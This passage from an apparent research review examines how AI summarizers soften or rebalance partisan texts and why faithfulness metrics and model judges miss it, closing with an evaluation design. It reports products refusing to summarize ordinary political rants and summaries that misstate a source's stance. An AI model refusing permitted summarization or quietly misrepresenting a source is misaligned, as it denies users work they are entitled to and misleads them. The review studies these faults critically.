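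The 36% can be reconciled with Suzgun and colleagues' results because they scored one fact per question, while Forum AI, like the broadcasters in the EBU study, judged whole answers. If a chatbot gets each fact right 95.6% of the time and its errors are independent, an answer with ten facts has a 36% chance of containing at least one mistake. The match with Forum AI's figure is a coincidence, but the calculation shows how a low error rate per fact can still produce mistakes in about a third of answers.

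Citations don't always help readers find mistakes. NPR describes a Washington University in St. Louis study of Google's AI Overviews in which the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims. Few of those claims were fabricated, and most lacked a citation.

### What readers take from a summary

Search engines usually put the summary above the links, so people often read it first. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used product reviews to test how much this position matters. They showed 278 people four products, including a camera and a dog leash. For each product, participants first read the description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or some of the reviews, and finally whichever they had not yet seen. After each step, they rated the product and how likely they were to buy it for a friend.

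The summary had more influence when it came before the customer reviews than when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, and only the reviews could overturn a first impression. Negative summaries moved opinions more than positive ones did. Participants consistently called the reviews more helpful, even when the summary had influenced them more, so people may not notice how much a summary affects them.

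If politics works the same way, someone who reads a mild summary of the bus-lane monologue and then hears the recording might still revise their view of it. But many people never hear the recording, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people who see AI summaries are less likely to click on links. However, few people have strong prior opinions about dog leashes, so a political summary would probably change a committed partisan's mind less.

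The most relevant finding comes from an experiment by Govers and colleagues on social media discussions. According to Wang and colleagues, AI summaries in that experiment led people to think that polarized threads were balanced. One would expect this effect from softening and invented balance. Readers can misjudge what other people think in this way even if their own opinions stay the same. A city council member who relied on such a summary might underestimate how angry the shopkeepers are.

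Changed wording may also affect decisions, but the evidence is less direct. Alessa and colleagues report that models changed the sentiment of the source in 21.86% of cases, and warn that this could lead people to decide differently. They didn't test any readers, but assume an effect because people in earlier psychology research chose differently between the same options when the wording changed. This assumption is reasonable for product reviews, where the models most often turned positive reviews into neutral summaries, but harder to apply to an opinion column, which may not ask the reader to decide anything.

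Some experiments show that AI can alter what people remember. MIT Media Lab's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it* describes one in which participants watched footage of an armed robbery and then answered a chatbot's questions. Misleading suggestions in the questions could change their testimony. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* describes another, in which people either read an AI summary of an article or discussed the article with a chatbot. Some of the summaries and discussions included false points. Participants then had to say which of 15 points, five of them false, had appeared in the article. Slight misinformation in a conversation could make people more likely to form false memories.

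The researchers planted those errors, and outright false points are easier to test for than a weakened accusation. But the same design would work for softening. Participants could hear the host's monologue, read a summary in which he "questions the mayor's openness", and say a day later whether he had called her a liar. People who read only the summary would have no memory of the monologue to distort, but they would have a wrong belief about the host from the start.

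### Whether calmer summaries reduce polarization

Xia and colleagues suggest that softened summaries could reduce partisan hostility and that summaries which add anger or slant could deepen divisions, but their audit did not test either idea on readers. No published experiment seems to have tested whether softened summaries of partisan articles change how people feel about their political opponents.

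The closest evidence comes from headlines. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) showed US Republicans ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal channel. Each participant saw some headlines in their original form and others in which a language model had replaced emotional and moralizing words with milder ones. The milder words did not affect how trustworthy or complete participants found the headlines, or how willing they were to consider the views expressed.

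In a second experiment, the model also changed how the headlines framed the issue. This time conservatives trusted the headlines more and were more willing to engage with them, and liberals did not react against the change. The study didn't measure hostility toward the other party, and a headline is much shorter than a summary. Still, the results are a problem for the hope that softening will bring people together, because rewording helped only when it changed the argument itself, not when it left most of it intact. A summarizer that did the same would appeal more to opponents because it represented the author's argument less faithfully.

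Feroz and Kunst also had six models simulate the participants. In the first experiment, the simulated conservatives responded strongly to the milder words, but the real conservatives did not. A company that tested its summaries only on simulated readers could wrongly conclude that softening the wording works.

Readers on both sides can approve of the same political answer. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 people rated AI answers on 20 political issues. For every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 for approval among both liberals and conservatives. This gives companies a reason to train models to give balanced answers. But approval is a poor test of a summary, because people who have never heard the bus-lane monologue might well prefer an even-handed summary of it to a correct one.

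### A model of repeated softening

A small change in one summary may matter little, but its effects could build up if people form opinions from softened texts and then write new texts that models soften again. Tsirtsis and colleagues, who also ran the rewriting experiments on social media posts, describe this kind of feedback with a mathematical model. Each person has an opinion x between 0 (against) and 1 (in favor). When the person expresses it with a language model's help, other people see

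f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

where ν (the Greek letter nu) is the point toward which the model pulls opinions, and m is the share of the original opinion that survives. If m is 1, the text comes through unchanged. If m is 0, every text expresses ν.

Suppose everyone starts at 0.8, the language model keeps 90% of each opinion (m = 0.9), and it pulls toward an exactly neutral 0.5. After one pass, the opinion that others read is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77. Suppose also that everyone has a stubbornness of 0.2, so that each new opinion is 20% the person's original view and 80% what they have just read. The next opinion is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.77 = 0.776. The process repeats:

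| Round | Opinion people hold | Opinion others read |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.800 | 0.770 |
| 1 | 0.776 | 0.748 |
| 2 | 0.759 | 0.733 |
| 3 | 0.746 | 0.722 |
| Equilibrium | 0.714 | 0.693 |

Opinions stop changing when the new opinion equals the old one, or x = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.05). This gives x = 0.20 / 0.28, or about 0.71. A single pass changes the expressed opinion by 0.03, but repeated passes change people's beliefs by almost three times as much. Without stubbornness, their beliefs would drift all the way to 0.5.

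Tsirtsis and colleagues built the model to describe people who use AI to write, so applying it to summaries is an extension. The extension assumes that people form their views from summaries of one another's columns, posts or broadcasts. If only half of what they read had passed through a summarizer, the equilibrium in this example would be 0.75.

The extension also shows why unequal softening could matter. Suppose two camps read only their own side's media, and one starts at 0.8 on a conservative policy and the other at 0.2. If summaries soften both sides' texts equally, the camps end up at about 0.71 and 0.29, and the midpoint stays at 0.5. If summaries soften only the conservative texts, the camps end up at 0.71 and 0.20, and the midpoint falls to 0.46. In the browser audit, Edge softened right-leaning articles more than left-leaning ones, but it softened both, so it would shift the midpoint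 less in this model.

The model assumes that people always move toward what they read, which may not hold for partisans. Feroz and Kunst discuss the hostile media effect, the well-established tendency of partisans to see neutral coverage as biased against them. A conservative who finds a neutral summary insulting might not move toward it, and might move away. The example's values for m and stubbornness are also only illustrative. To estimate m for a real product, researchers would have to score the opinion in each source and its summary on the same scale. They would need a separate experiment to measure how far readers move in response.

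## How faithfulness metrics work and where they fail on partisan text

Researchers need a program to measure how much of an opinion survives in thousands of summaries. Most of these programs, called metrics or checkers, test whether the source supports what the summary says. On ordinary news, the better ones match human judgments in more than 80% of cases. They are much worse at detecting what a summary leaves out, and many can't distinguish a reported accusation from an endorsed one.

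### Precision and coverage

Three fractions describe what a checker can measure:

Precision = statements in the summary that the source supports ÷ all statements in the summary

Coverage = important source claims that the summary keeps ÷ all important source claims

Weighted coverage = total weight of the claims kept ÷ total weight of all the claims

Suppose we give the alleged lie (C1) and the call for a recall (C2) in the bus-lane monologue a weight of 3 each, the donor's contract (C3) and the lost trade (C4) 2 each, and the cost (C5) and the faster buses (C6) 1 each. The weights add up to 12.

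| Claims kept | Precision | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 to C3 | 3/3 = 100% | 3/6 = 50% | 8/12 = 67% |
| C4 to C6 | 3/3 = 100% | 3/6 = 50% | 4/12 = 33% |

Only weighted coverage distinguishes a summary of the host's attack from one of a transport budget. The order of the weights matters more than their exact values, since the earlier weighting, from six down to one, gave the second summary a similar score (29%).

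A metric that weights sentences by importance still needs a way to set the weights. *OmitEHR* (2026), a system for finding omissions in summaries of hospital records, learns them from past summaries by clinicians. It defines a sentence's importance as the probability that a clinician would include it. The same method could fail on political texts, because if past summarizers tended to leave out accusations, the system would give accusations low weights.

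Language models aren't reliable at weighting details by importance either. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), two models graded the importance of details in medical consultations. Their agreement was 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a written grading guide, a different pair of models reached 0.66 on a larger set of details.

A summary can also preserve part of a claim. *OmitEHR* labels each source sentence as absent from the summary, indirectly reflected in it, or directly stated in it. If an indirect mention received half the points, "the host questions the mayor's openness" would get 1.5 of the 3 points for C1.

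### Word overlap and embedding similarity

ROUGE, a long-established family of metrics, counts the words that a summary shares with another text, usually a summary written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighboring words. The simplest score is the share of the human summary's words or pairs that also appear in the model's summary.

Suppose the human summary is "The host accuses the mayor of lying to shopkeepers." The sentence "The host clears the mayor of lying to shopkeepers" contains eight of its nine words, so it scores 89% on ROUGE-1, although it reverses the meaning. "He says she deceived local traders" is a fair paraphrase but scores zero.

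Cunningham and colleagues invented a debate about doughnuts. A summary that swapped two speakers' opinions scored 0.58 on ROUGE-2, while an accurate paraphrase scored only 0.07.

BERTScore compares meanings instead of exact words, in four steps:

1. A language model converts each word of both texts into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the word's meaning in context.
2. For each word in the summary, the program finds the most similar word in the other text. The average of these similarities is the precision, P.
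3. It does the same for each word in the other text, which gives the recall, R.
4. It combines the two as 2PR/(P + R).

This gives "deceived" some credit for resembling "lying". But "clears" and "accuses" may also have similar embeddings, because both appear in sentences about wrongdoing.

Other metrics convert the article and the summary into one embedding each and score how similar the two are. *Focus On Facts* (2026) compared such scores with experts' ratings of how consistent 1,600 news summaries were with their articles. The correlation was 0.21 for an ordinary embedding model and 0.02 for a version trained to be more sensitive to facts. The second model may have penalized faithful summaries just because they left out parts of the article, which all summaries do.

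*Real-World Summarization* (2025) found that word overlap matched human judgment well in one business application, and recommends it when no better metric is available. Word overlap is riskier for partisan text, where changing one verb can turn an accusation into a defense.

### Entailment, questions and claims

A text entails a sentence if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the sentence. An entailment checker is a model trained on labeled examples to estimate this. *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of clinical trial summaries, compares each sentence of a summary with the trial record and reports the share of sentences with an entailment probability above 0.5. If four sentences have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the summary scores 75%. *PrefixNLI* (2025) similarly uses a checker called MiniCheck, which gives a yes or no for each sentence.

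Question-answering metrics compare answers drawn from the summary with answers drawn from the source. One program writes questions about the summary, such as "How much does the plan cost?", and another answers them using each text. This measures precision, but measuring coverage requires writing the questions from the source.

A sentence can contain both supported and unsupported claims, as in "The mayor, whose donor got the contract, denies lying." Claim-based metrics therefore split a summary into small statements and check each one against the source, much as the browser audit did with standalone sentences. The reverse procedure is to list the source's claims and look for each in the summary.

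The most flexible checker is a language model used as a judge, because it can apply almost any definition of an error if the instructions state it. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues gave models an article and a summary and told them to copy the first unsupported phrase or answer "none".

### The same claim with and without its speaker

Consider two ways to summarize the host's figure for lost trade (C4):

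- Unattributed: "Shops have lost a third of their trade."
- Attributed: "The host says shops have lost a third of their trade."

No published study seems to have compared the main kinds of checker on a pair like this, so the results in the table are predictions based on how each one works.

| Checker | Can it tell them apart? |
|---|---|
| Word overlap with the transcript | Yes, but it prefers the unattributed sentence |
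| Embedding similarity | Not reliably |
| Entailment | Usually not, because both pass |
| Questions written from the summary | Usually not, because both get matching answers |
| Questions written from the source | Yes, if one of them is "Who says so?" |
| Claim checking | Only if each claim includes its speaker |
| Language model as judge | Only if the instructions require attribution |

Word overlap wrongly scores the unattributed sentence higher than the attributed one because the phrase "the host says" never appears in the transcript. Seven of the eight words in the unattributed sentence appear there (88%), compared with eight of the eleven in the attributed one (73%).

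Entailment has a more basic problem, because its definition assumes that the source is true. If the host says the shops lost a third of their trade, a summary that states the loss as fact passes. A strict checker might even reject a sentence that attributes the claim to the host if the transcript doesn't name the speaker, because nothing in the text shows that a host is talking.

Some test data relies on the same assumption. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, told annotators to treat quotations with a clear source as reliable, so a summary could state their content as fact. A summary had to express doubt only if the source was anonymous. That may be reasonable for quotations from official statistics. But on partisan news, a checker that matched these labels perfectly would accept "the mayor lied" whenever the article quoted a named person saying so.

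### How well current checkers agree with people

Ding and colleagues tested checkers on 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries, including some by GPT-5. The table gives results for six of the checkers. Balanced accuracy is the average of a checker's accuracy on faithful and unfaithful sentences, so guessing scores 50%.

| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Unfaithful sentences caught | Flags that were correct |
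|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with relevant web pages | 83.6% | 72% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 71% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.3% | 65% | 68% |
| Lynx 70B | 66.1% | 39% | 54% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 60.8% | 26% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.4% | 21% | 90% |

Even GPT-5 missed more than a quarter of the unfaithful sentences. Its lead may be slightly inflated, because it was one of five models that helped the researchers find labels to recheck. MiniCheck's result is surprising, since *PrefixNLI* calls the same 7B version the state of the art and cites evidence that it agrees closely with people. A checker's reputation on one set of summaries is evidently a poor predictor of how it will do on another. Models newer than GPT-5 probably do better.

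Atasoy and colleagues report higher agreement, with GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash matching the human labels for 86–89% of summaries in two older collections of news. But only 18% of summaries in the larger collection had errors, so a checker that approved every summary would have matched 82% of the labels.

Some of the remaining disagreements were human mistakes. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of cases where both models rejected the original label, and sided with the models in 71% of cases in one collection and 87% in the other. The researchers had read the models' explanations first, which may have swayed them.

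People can also be too lenient. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. To test whether human labels follow this rule, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five models check each sentence of summaries that people had judged as a whole. In two of four collections, the human labels matched the average of the sentence verdicts better than they matched the strict rule, whichever model did the checking. In the other two, this was true for three of the five models.

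The researchers then reviewed summaries that people had called faithful even though all five models had flagged the same sentence. Depending on the collection, between 50% and 89% of the flagged sentences they checked were unfaithful, though each sample had only 10 to 28 sentences. A checker that often agrees with people may therefore be missing the same errors they miss. A summary of the bus-lane dispute could easily pass both human and automated review if it had three accurate sentences about the budget and one that misidentified who made the accusation of lying.

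These tests mostly used ordinary news, so their results may not apply to talk shows, where more of the meaning depends on who is speaking and how angrily.

### Omissions cost nothing under precision

A summary can reach 100% precision by making one safe statement and leaving out everything else. In their usual form, question-answering and entailment metrics can also give such a summary a high score. Because these metrics are limited in measuring completeness, *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) compared them with other metrics only on faithfulness.

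Fox and colleagues found that language model judges rarely notice omissions, though in principle they could. They took accurate notes of medical consultations and made flawed copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered. They then measured how often a judge rated the flawed copy below the original, where 0.5 is chance. Eight versions of the judge scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Rewording the instructions or having the judge vote several times didn't fix this.

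When a summary omits something, the judge has no text to examine. Omissions were detected better when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. For the monologue, this would mean replacing the question "Is anything missing?" with "Does the summary say that the host accuses the mayor of lying?"

A system that checked each fact separately flagged 24.6% of notes with omissions and 2.7% of complete ones. A single prompt that combined the steps flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. Both methods struggled when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Similarly, if a political summary drops an accusation against a mayor but later mentions "the dispute over the mayor's honesty", a checker may count the accusation as included.

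The method of Karkehabadi and colleagues alters a fact in the source, so it doesn't have to search the summary. It scored 0.83 with one small model, Falcon-7B, before the adjustment for harmless changes in wording. The best method that only compared the texts scored 0.64, and chance is 0.5. But their method needs access to a model's probabilities.

### A weaker stance can pass an entailment check

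Entailment-based metrics check whether a summary follows from its source, but not whether the source's claims follow from the summary. If a host accuses a mayor of lying, the summary "the host questions the mayor's openness" passes even though it softens the accusation. Checking whether the accusation follows from the summary would expose the difference. No published study seems to have measured how often checkers approve softened accusations, so the conclusion that they do rests on the definition of entailment.

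Some checkers penalize rewording that doesn't change the meaning. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, found that MiniCheck and another trained checker, UniEval, often gave lower scores to sentences reworded with a negation. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) also found that negation affected some of the six metrics it tested. If an article says the mayor lied, such a checker might give a low score to "the mayor did not tell the truth", which keeps the accusation, and approve a vague sentence about her openness.

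Padding can also hide a distortion. Most of the metrics that Ramprasad and Wallace tested gave an unfaithful summary a higher score after they added random sentences from the source, even though the error remained. This is partly because of how precision is calculated. If one of a summary's two statements is false, its precision is 50%. Adding two true statements raises it to 75%.

Deas and McKeown found that their metrics for measuring stance hardly agreed with people. For a side's stance, its target and its intensity, the metrics' correlations with the political science students' ratings were between −0.10 and 0.09. The metrics ranked three language models in roughly the same order as the students did, so they may help to compare models, but they can't identify which summaries are distorted.

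Metrics such as ROUGE, which compare a summary with a human-written reference, can also miss political distortion. Liu and colleagues found that reference summaries often had a different political label from their articles. If the reference softened the author's view, a model's summary could earn a higher ROUGE score by softening it too.

### A true correction can count as an error or be excused

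If a host gives a figure of a third when the true figure is a tenth, a strict checker should reject a summary that says a tenth. A judge with access to the true figure might accept that summary.

Ramprasad and Wallace tested whether a model scoring summaries for faithfulness favors true claims that the source doesn't support. They had GPT-4o-mini score two summaries of each of a set of Wikipedia articles that had been altered to contain a false claim. The faithful summary repeated the false claim, and the other replaced it with the true fact. GPT-4o-mini preferred the unfaithful summary in 3.1% of cases. When the articles were accurate and the unfaithful summary was false, it preferred the unfaithful one in only 0.2%.

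The preference for true statements was rare, and GPT-4o-mini is now old. But the errors would be most common for speakers who make many false claims, so a judge with this preference would tend to miss silent corrections where they matter most.

Additions that don't contradict the source are harder to classify. Ding and colleagues created a separate category for sentences that follow from the source only with outside knowledge. For example, "The mayor denies lying" would belong in this category if she had denied it in public but the source didn't mention it. About 9% of the sentences in their data fell into this category, and the language models they tested usually labeled them as faithful.

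The definitions behind faithfulness metrics assume that the source is factually correct. This fails when a host gets a figure wrong. For example, a summary might say "Shops lost a tenth of their trade", which contradicts the host's monologue but agrees with tax records. The definitions have no clear place for such a sentence.

Human raters can receive equally awkward instructions. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) defines a faithful summary for its raters as one whose claims are all factually accurate. Raters check the claims against the source first, but may use outside references for general knowledge that the source takes for granted. They might therefore excuse a summary that silently corrects a well-known date, though probably not one that corrects the shops' losses.

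### Checkers and judges can lean politically

Deas and McKeown also found signs of political bias in the metrics themselves. AlignScore, a trained checker, gave higher average scores to summaries of right-wing views than to summaries of left-wing views for all 11 models they tested. For GPT-4o, the averages were 51.8 out of 100 for right-wing views and 41.0 for left-wing views. BERTScore and BLEURT, which compare summaries with human references, mostly gave higher scores to summaries of left-wing views. Even if the models summarized one side better, that would not easily explain why different metrics gave higher scores to opposite sides.

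A party's name can change how a model labels a sentence. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, gave four models 200 statements about immigration from Austrian party manifestos. Each statement appeared once with no party named and once attributed to each of four parties. Naming the Greens made the models 13.9 percentage points more likely to label a statement as positive about immigration. Naming the far-right Freedom Party made them 17.2 points more likely to label it as negative.

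In an earlier experiment with the same statements, human coders also reacted to these two parties but not to the center-left and center-right ones, while the models reacted to all four. This matters because summaries often add a politician's party. If the host never mentions the mayor's party and the summary calls her a Democrat, a judge may see a change of stance that comes only from the label.

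Models can also miss strong opinions. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, had three small models label the stance of 280 tweets about abortion. Human annotators had labeled 67.5% of the tweets as opposed, but the models labeled only 28% to 44% that way and too many as neutral. Instructions that stressed safety and fairness lowered the share one model labeled as opposed from 44% to 37%. A labeler like this could miss that a summary softens an angry source, because it would already have mistaken the source for neutral.

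A model can get the total right while mislabeling many individual tweets. One of Kotte's models labeled 43.0% of another set of tweets as hate speech, exactly the correct share. But it missed 32% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24% of the others, and the two kinds of error canceled out.

Other labelers exaggerate political differences. Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, compared models' labels for 9,830 news articles with experts' labels. Positive sentiment toward topics such as Donald Trump moved both sets of labels to the right, but the effect was two to three times as large for models without special training. If a summary toned down its source's praise of Trump, such a model would probably overstate how much political slant the summary had lost. Training GPT-4o-mini on examples brought the effect closer to the experts'.

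The direction of the errors also depends on the topic. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found that every model it tested tended to label election news too far to the right. On race and racism, all but GPT erred to the left, and on abortion the models showed no clear tilt. Applying the same correction to every topic would therefore make some results worse.

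Some researchers try to balance these biases by combining judges. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) chose its judges partly for their ideological diversity, and *PoliticsBench* (2026) used versions of Grok, GPT and Claude that had shown different leanings in its own tests. The three *PoliticsBench* judges distinguished left from right, giving a left-wing text an average score of 50 and a right-wing text −62. But they gave a balanced text an average of 15.5, and their scores for it were so close together that all three must have placed it left of center. Averaging can't remove an error that all the judges share. However, the test used only one balanced text, which may itself have leaned slightly left.

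Knowing who a text is about doesn't always change a judge's scores much. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models discuss international conflicts, two judges scored pairs of answers with and without the names of the countries. Hiding the names changed the scores only slightly, and both judges ranked the models similarly. These judges were comparing two answers for unequal treatment, which may be easier than deciding how far left or right a single summary leans.

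## Designing a faithfulness evaluation for contested material

Someone must decide what counts as an error before a checker or panel of judges can grade a summary of a partisan source. If a summary of the bus-lane monologue says that the host "questions the mayor's openness", one evaluator may see a distortion and another an improvement. A reader who knows the tax records may care more about the host's wrong figure for lost trade.

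### Reproduce, tone down or correct

Liu and colleagues argue that a good summary preserves the author's perspective instead of neutralizing it. The best reason is that how strongly an author makes a claim is part of what they say. A host who says the mayor lied has made a more serious charge than one who says she communicated badly, and he should have to answer for it. A summary can keep the strength of a claim without copying its tone, which is a reply to critics who could object that forceful summaries spread abuse to more people.

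The argument for toning down inflammatory language in summaries begins with its effect on readers. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2022), in *NeuS*, trained models to turn a left-wing, a center and a right-wing article about the same event into one neutral summary, because slanted framing can increase polarization. *Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints* (2025) also tries to produce neutral summaries, by removing emotional language. The best evidence for toning down comes from Feroz and Kunst's headline experiments. When a model reframed MSNBC's opinion headlines, conservatives' trust in them rose by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, and liberals' trust rose by 0.16.

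One of those headlines, "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate", became "Trump's recent stance on the Civil Rights Act viewed as permitting discrimination", which turns the columnist's own accusation into the view of unnamed observers. When conservative raters compared the original headlines with the reframed ones, they reported a changed factual claim in 38% of their judgments. So readers may have trusted the new headlines more partly because the claims had changed.

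Neutrality is easier to defend in a summary of an event than in a summary of an opinion column. Lee and colleagues combined three outlets' accounts of the same news, and a reader who wants to know what happened doesn't need each outlet's adjectives. A summary of a column has to keep the columnist's argument, because that is what the reader asked for. Products call both of these "summaries", so an evaluator should state which one a test covers.

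The best argument for correcting falsehoods in a summary is that many people will read only the summary. If a host says that Mill Street lost a third of its trade, but tax records show it lost a tenth, attributing the figure to him doesn't tell readers that it is wrong. However, a summary that silently changes the number makes the host look more accurate than he was. The model's correction may also be wrong, and someone has to decide which disputed claims count as false.

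A marked note avoids most of these problems:

> A radio host says that shops on Mill Street have lost a third of their trade. [Summarizer's note: Tax records show a loss of a tenth.]

An evaluator can check the summary against the broadcast and the note against the tax records. The summary should be faithful even without the note.

There is some indirect evidence that readers would accept such labels. *When AI Rewrites the News* (Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) found that telling people about a language model's role in a news text modestly increased their trust without making the text seem less fair, but it tested disclosure rather than correction. Notes also add a risk of unfairness, because a model might correct one side's errors more readily than the other's. An evaluator should therefore count missing notes as well as wrong ones.

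### How the standard changes with the use

The same monologue might appear in a news digest, an archive record or a moderation log, which a platform's staff use to decide whether a broadcast broke the rules. Each calls for different treatment:

| Use | Accusation of lying | False figure for lost trade | "Getaway car" insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| News digest | Report at full strength in plain words | Attribute, and add a marked note | Can leave out |
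| Archive record | Report at full strength and quote | Keep the host's figure, with any correction in a separate field | Quote or index |
| Moderation log | Quote, and name the target | Keep the host's figure, and add a note if the rules cover misinformation | Quote exactly |

A small omission in a moderation log can make a speaker sound more extreme than he was. For example, if a host tells listeners to "get to the polls and throw her out" and the log keeps only "throw her out", readers could think he was urging violence rather than voting.

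The accusation keeps its full strength in all three uses, so a reasonable default is that a summary should preserve the author's claims and how strongly the author makes them, attribute them, and put everything else in a marked note. Under this default, a calmer tone is an error only if the use requires the original tone.

### What the developers' own tests omit

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025. Neither company designed its test for summaries, and some behavior that scores well on these tests would be a mistake in a summary.

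OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side where several are legitimate, and refusing without a good reason. OpenAI left out behavior that depends on web search. The questions have no source texts, so the test can't measure whether a model misrepresents a source.

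The rule against stating opinions as the model's own would work well for summaries, since it would catch a summary that states "the mayor lied" without attribution. The rule about amplifying a user's slant could be misapplied. If a user pastes in the monologue, a careless grader might treat the host's anger as the user's and penalize a summary for conveying it. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show political bias, but it attributes this partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions, so the figure is weak evidence about summaries of partisan columns.

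Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair approaching a topic from opposite sides. The tasks it names include persuasive essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence, but not summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether a model helped both sides equally, whether it acknowledged opposing views, and whether it refused. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its responses, the highest share of the models tested. Anthropic treats this as a sign of considering counterarguments, but a summary that adds a counterargument the source never mentions makes the source look more balanced than it is.

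Comparing pairs is a good way to find unequal treatment, but it can miss distortions that affect both sides equally. For example, a model that turned every accusation into a "question" could look even-handed. Graders can also be too lenient. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer was pleasant and neutral but failed to do what the user had asked.

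*Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more recent test that does grade summaries of legislative transcripts. A language model scored each summary from 1 to 5 on coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and neutrality. Neutrality meant not endorsing partisan views, a sensible definition because a summary can still report them. But none of the four scores measured whether a summary preserved the speaker's stance, and the study left expert human ratings to future work.

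### Step 1: Choose and match the sources

The evaluator should choose outlets and programs before trying any product on them, include some of the most extreme, and keep sources in the results even if a product refuses them. Xia and colleagues dropped Breitbart and ZeroHedge from their browser audit after the browsers refused them. That was reasonable for measuring tone, but it would hide failures in a faithfulness evaluation. Suppose a product refuses 20 of 100 sources and summarizes 60 of the other 80 faithfully. Its success rate is 60%, but dropping the refused sources would raise it to 75%.

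A refusal to summarize can be an error even by a developer's own rules. OpenAI's published rules let its models transform some restricted material that a user supplies, as the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* explains. Summarizing is a kind of transformation, and an ordinary political rant is much less sensitive than most restricted material.

The evaluator should match left-wing and right-wing texts on topic, length and intensity. To match topics, the evaluator can start with the 3,564 sets of articles that Lee and colleagues collected from AllSides, a website that shows how left, center and right outlets cover the same event. But a set may contain a furious column from one side and a dry report from the other. It helps to match columns with columns and to have people rate how strongly each author condemns or praises someone.

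Those ratings should measure the author's attitude, not how grim the subject is. As Lee and colleagues point out, even a neutral report of a terrorist attack uses negative words. An evaluator who ignores this distinction might pair a calm report on a bombing with an angry column about taxes.

Some extreme texts will have no match on the other side. Dropping them would remove the material that matters most, so the evaluator should report their results separately. A set of texts that differ only in the politician's party would show whether the product treats the parties differently.

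### Step 2: Label the claims before seeing any summary

Annotators should list each source's claims and rate their importance before they see a summary. Otherwise, they may assume that whatever the summary kept was important. For each claim, they should also record who made it, how certain the speaker was, and whether it was stated or only hinted at. In the monologue, the host states that the mayor lied, but he only hints that her donor got the contract corruptly. A summary that says he "accuses the mayor of corruption" would present that hint as an explicit accusation.

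Labelers from opposing camps may disagree about which claims matter. The table shows invented weights for the monologue:

| Claim | Supporter of the host | Supporter of the mayor |
|---|---|---|
| C1: The mayor lied | 3 | 1 |
| C2: Voters should recall her | 3 | 3 |
| C3: Her donor got the contract | 2 | 1 |
| C4: Shops lost a third of their trade | 2 | 2 |
| C5: The plan costs $40 million | 1 | 2 |
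| C6: Buses run faster | 1 | 3 |

A summary that keeps only C4 to C6 has a weighted coverage of 33% with the first set of weights and 58% (7/12) with the second. The mayor's supporter probably weighted the claims by how much they matter to the bus-lane debate rather than to the host. It would be better to ask labelers which omission the host would complain about most. If they still disagree, the evaluator should publish the results for both sets of weights.

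### Step 3: Collect summaries from people and products

Journalists should summarize the same sources as the AI products, at the same length and without seeing the products' summaries. Without this baseline, an evaluator can't tell a fault of AI from a normal effect of summarizing. If the journalists soften a quarter of the angry columns and a product softens a third, the product's excess over the baseline is about eight percentage points.

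Length limits and instructions can change the results a lot. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* repeats a Washington Post experiment in which GPT-5.5 answered political questions in at most 30 words. The Post had found that 80% of the answers gave only left-leaning arguments, and the repeat got similar results. Without the word limit, the share fell to 62%. Without any of the Post's standing instructions, such as one to write at a ninth-grade level, it fell to 34%.

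Those were answers to questions, but a 30-word summary of a column would leave just as little room. The evaluator should therefore publish the prompt, the length limit, the product's version and the date. The evaluator should also test both the default setting, which most people use, and a fixed length, which allows a fair comparison between products. Each summary needs a new conversation, and repeated runs on some sources would show how much results vary by chance.

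### Step 4: Report each kind of error separately

| Measure | What to report for each political side |
|---|---|
| Refusals | Share of all sources that the product declined to summarize |
| Precision | Average across summaries |
| Weighted coverage | Average across summaries, using the weights from step 2 |
| Attribution | Share of reported claims that the summary credits to the right speaker |
| Stance change | Shares of summaries with a weaker, stronger or reversed stance |
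| Emotional change | Shares of summaries with less or more anger, and the same for fear |
| Added balance | Share of summaries with invented balance, not counting marked notes |

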